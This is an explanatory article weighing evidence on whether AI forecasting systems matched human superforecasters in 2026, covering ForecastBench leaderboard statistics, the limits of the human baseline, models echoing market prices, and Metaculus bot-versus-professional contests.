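The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported parity in July 2026, four months before the date it had projected in October 2025, and eight and ten months before the two dates it had projected in March 2026. All three intervals include July 2026, though the interval for the Brier Index began only in April. The October projection was the closest, even though FRI had more data by March.

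The separate projections were fairly accurate. FRI said that AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, a month before the projected date. On market questions, a system ranked above the superforecasters for the first time in July, four months after the projected date. These results are only modest evidence for the method, because the intervals were between 17 and 45 months wide and each can be checked against only one outcome.

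The overall projections may also have been more accurate than they look. The line gives the date when the best AI system's score equals the superforecasters' score, whereas FRI reported in July that it could no longer tell the two apart statistically, which normally happens earlier. The superforecasters still ranked first on the leaderboard of 6 July 2026, as reproduced by the AI company Lightning Rod, with a Brier Index of 69.3. At an improvement rate of 0.016 a year, a system that trails by 0.005 on the Brier score would take about four months to catch up. The distinction also matters for the LEAP survey, which asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score.

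A change in the entrants probably brought parity forward as well. In October 2025 the models on the leaderboard had basic prompts and no access to news, and FRI said this probably understated what AI could do. That month it opened the tournament to outside teams. A trend line fitted mostly to plain models couldn't account for how much those teams would gain from search and from combining models.

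In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that people who extend lines on graphs had "long predicted" that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and linked to FRI's projections. FRI had projected its first date only nine months earlier, but all of its central dates fell within those two years.

FRI regards forecasting as "a valuable proxy for general intelligence" because it requires gathering data, reasoning about causes and weighing probabilities. The 2024 results partly support this, since models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings tended to forecast better. But the ratings accounted for only 47% of the variation in accuracy, so a model can forecast much better or worse than others with similar ratings.

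The systems that reached parity also had help that an ordinary chatbot lacks. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. The date of parity on the tournament leaderboard is therefore a better measure of when well-built forecasting systems matched superforecasters than of when the models inside them did. Cowen said in 2025 that matching superforecasters would not be superintelligence.

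Alexander also thinks it is still unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, which ForecastBench does not include, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. A forecaster could estimate the chance of each event very well without knowing how one affects the other, which is often what decision-makers need to know.

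## Whether AI systems reached parity in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that it could not statistically distinguish any of four AI entries on the tournament leaderboard from the superforecaster median. One entry was from Cassi AI, two were from xAI and one was from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the highest-ranked AI entry, and on market questions it ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before. An anonymous ensemble also ranked above them on those questions.

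Cassi's system breaks each question into sub-questions, writes search queries, collects current information and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. Cassi already used much the same design in January, and later mostly changed how the system gathers and organises information.

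FRI considered the market result significant because models have an advantage on dataset questions, where it helps to look up a lot of data and work out how often something has happened before. Market questions often require judgment about one-off events, but not all do. Good Judgment pointed out that FRI's examples included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach much like a dataset question. Dominus also found that half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so their outcomes already seemed nearly certain before anyone made a forecast.

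### What the p-values mean

FRI gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Each is the probability that the superforecasters would lead by at least as much as FRI measured if the AI system were equally accurate. Researchers usually claim a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05, so FRI could not conclude that the superforecasters were better.

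That is weaker than showing that the two are equal, because a high p-value can also come from too little data. With only ten questions, FRI would have struggled to tell even a mediocre system from the superforecasters. A p-value of 0.14 means that the DeepMind entry trailed by about 1.1 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from an AI lead of 0.9 standard errors to a deficit of 3.0, so the true deficit could be almost three times the measured one. Cassi was much closer to a tie, with a measured deficit of only about 0.2 standard errors.

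To show equality, FRI would have had to set in advance the largest gap it would ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap fell within that limit. The data on market questions are far from precise enough for this. Dominus put Cassi's adjusted market score in August at −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' at −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi was ahead by 0.005, but combining the two intervals gives a range from a Cassi lead of 0.029 to a deficit of 0.020, more than the superforecasters' measured advantage over the market.

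FRI was fairly careful, saying that the results were "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance" and could shift as more questions resolved. Its shorter version on X said that several models were "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters", which Good Judgment called clickbait. The statement on X is accurate, but many readers will have taken it to mean that FRI had shown the models and superforecasters to be equal.

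FRI also reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, with three from the company Torchcast at the top. Until shortly before, only one DeepMind entry had done so. Good Judgment had dismissed the DeepMind entries' brief lead on that leaderboard in March as "noise in a small sample". Seventeen entries are harder to dismiss, but they answer many of the same questions, so one favourable batch of questions could improve most of their scores at once.

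### The frozen human standard

Good Judgment's main objection is that FRI compares improving AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made only once, in July 2024. The company, whose business depends on superforecasters, also said that it had not seen language models match them in client work, but it gave no figures and acknowledged that the sample was small.

Superforecasters have probably improved since 2024 because they now have AI to help them, so their old forecasts may be an unfair standard. If they had not improved, the main problem with using those forecasts would be the long chain of comparisons between rounds. De Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier had thought that language models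 could not compete with the best human forecasters.

FRI has promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but either allowing or forbidding AI would complicate the comparison. If forecasters can use AI, the round would compare AI systems with people who have AI assistance. If they can't, they would lose tools they normally use. FRI could run both versions, but it would need more superforecasters or more of their time.

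Another round like the last one would again compare people and current systems on the same questions, which makes it more useful than Good Judgment implies in expecting it to "merely reset the clock". It would still not let forecasters revise their answers. Good Judgment would prefer a contest in which forecasters update continuously, on questions chosen by public and private decision-makers.

No results from the new round appear to have come out by early December 2026. On 19 November, Alexander, who had recently talked to people at FRI, still linked to the July report as the evidence for parity on ForecastBench.

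On 11 August, Cassi's system had a Brier Index of 76.6 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters, according to Dominus. The order may have changed since. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) also puts the company's agent ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench. If this comparison uses the preliminary leaderboard, it covers only dataset questions.

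The 50-day wait also keeps the newest systems off the tournament leaderboard. Cassi's entry is labelled 10 May 2026, and Dominus found that an AI system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, 50 days later. Cassi's system was therefore probably ahead from the day it became eligible. A model released in November 2026 cannot appear on the tournament leaderboard before 21 December.

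More recently, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the election. The scores were calculated as if the Democrat had won Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters would have led either way.

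The superforecasters' lead over the market is less impressive than 16 separate wins would be. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, they gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and all four Democrats won. A single national swing could explain most of that. The comparison also included no AI system, so it doesn't show whether one would have done as well.

### Copying the market price

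Some models repeat the market forecast they are given. FRI found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was shown, as Good Judgment noted in April. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

Dominus measured how much the price helps. FRI runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price (the "freeze value") in the prompt and once without. Across 30 pairs, covering 2,916 matched forecasts, the price improved the score in 29, and the median gain was 15.7 points on the Brier Index. The table compares typical scores from those runs with the August scores of the leading forecasters.

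| Forecaster or method | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| FRI's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the freeze value unchanged | 70.9 |
| Submitting the due-date price unchanged | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

FRI's models did barely better than always forecasting 50% when they weren't given the market price. When they were given it, they did worse than if they had simply copied it, so their changes made the forecast less accurate on average. These models used simple prompts, unlike the elaborate systems at the top of the leaderboard.

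Good Judgment said in July that nobody had explored whether the top systems were making their own forecasts or repackaging market prices. Dominus's figures show that Cassi's system scored about four points more than the expected score from submitting the due-date price, so simple copying is unlikely to explain its result. The system could still have made small, useful corrections to market prices, as could the superforecasters, who also saw them.

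Cassi may also have been lucky. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The correction matters because, with so many entries, some will look good by chance. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If all of them were exactly as good as the market, about two would still pass an uncorrected test for beating it. Two entries did pass, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

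Dominus thinks it fair to report those two results without the correction because FRI and Good Judgment had singled out the two forecasters weeks earlier. The argument works well for the superforecasters' result, because they have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which FRI singled out because it topped the leaderboard. Many of the questions that put it there were also in Dominus's test. Choosing the best of hundreds of entries and then testing it on much of the same data favours a lucky entry, so new questions would give a fairer test.

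Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown (the freeze value), but the test used the due-date price, which is newer and more accurate. An entry that copied the freeze value perfectly would therefore tend to fail. Dominus also compared published index scores with the score for copying the freeze value. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored at or below it and 69 scored above it, although Dominus did not test whether those 69 leads were larger than chance would produce.

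Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s.

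That is a small win, because a market price of 92% adds only 0.0064 to the Brier score when the event happens, and the Fed makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year. Good Judgment also argues that an AI system anchored to market prices cannot correct for a market's overreaction. This doesn't follow, because a system can start from the market price and still adjust its forecast when the price has moved too far.

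### Live contests on Metaculus

Evidence from outside ForecastBench varies a lot in quality. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system had equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench questions, but this was a backtest, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. The system's web searches could therefore find articles written after the events, and a few leaked answers can noticeably raise a score.

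Metaculus avoids this in its FutureEval contests, where AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. It also picks the ten bots for the bot team by their results on questions that the professionals do not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions that decide the contest.

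In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question, with a 95% interval from 11.41 to 28.63. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported that the bots trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions in the next contest with professionals, held in spring 2026, with an interval from a deficit of 4.87 to a lead of 2.37. The two intervals are far apart, so the gap almost certainly narrowed. Metaculus had not yet published the spring analysis when Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had led every contest "by a large margin".

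Wilson reported in December that the bots trailed by 0.26 points in summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.935. This gap and p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly six points either side of zero, so either team could have been a few points better, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

In the spring, the professionals and the bots were nearly level on average, but the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each side were equally likely to win each one. The average was close because the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no questions, although Metaculus warns that both groups of questions were small. ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions, but FRI planned to add questions about quantities in fall 2026.

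Individual bots did worse than the team. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four of the ten did. The summer result is strong for those four because, with 274 bots competing, it was more likely that at least one would score well by luck. Combining bots had limited benefit, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

Cassi also had a bot in the spring contest. It finished behind all ten professionals, averaging 17.4 points against 18.6 for the lowest-scoring professional, a difference that chance could easily explain. The contest ended in mid-April, a few weeks before the date on Cassi's ForecastBench entry, so the bot and the entry may not have been the same system.

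Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament where they compete against people. On 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup, Cassi's was fourth, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, whose company's bot came third in the spring Cup, described such successes as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".
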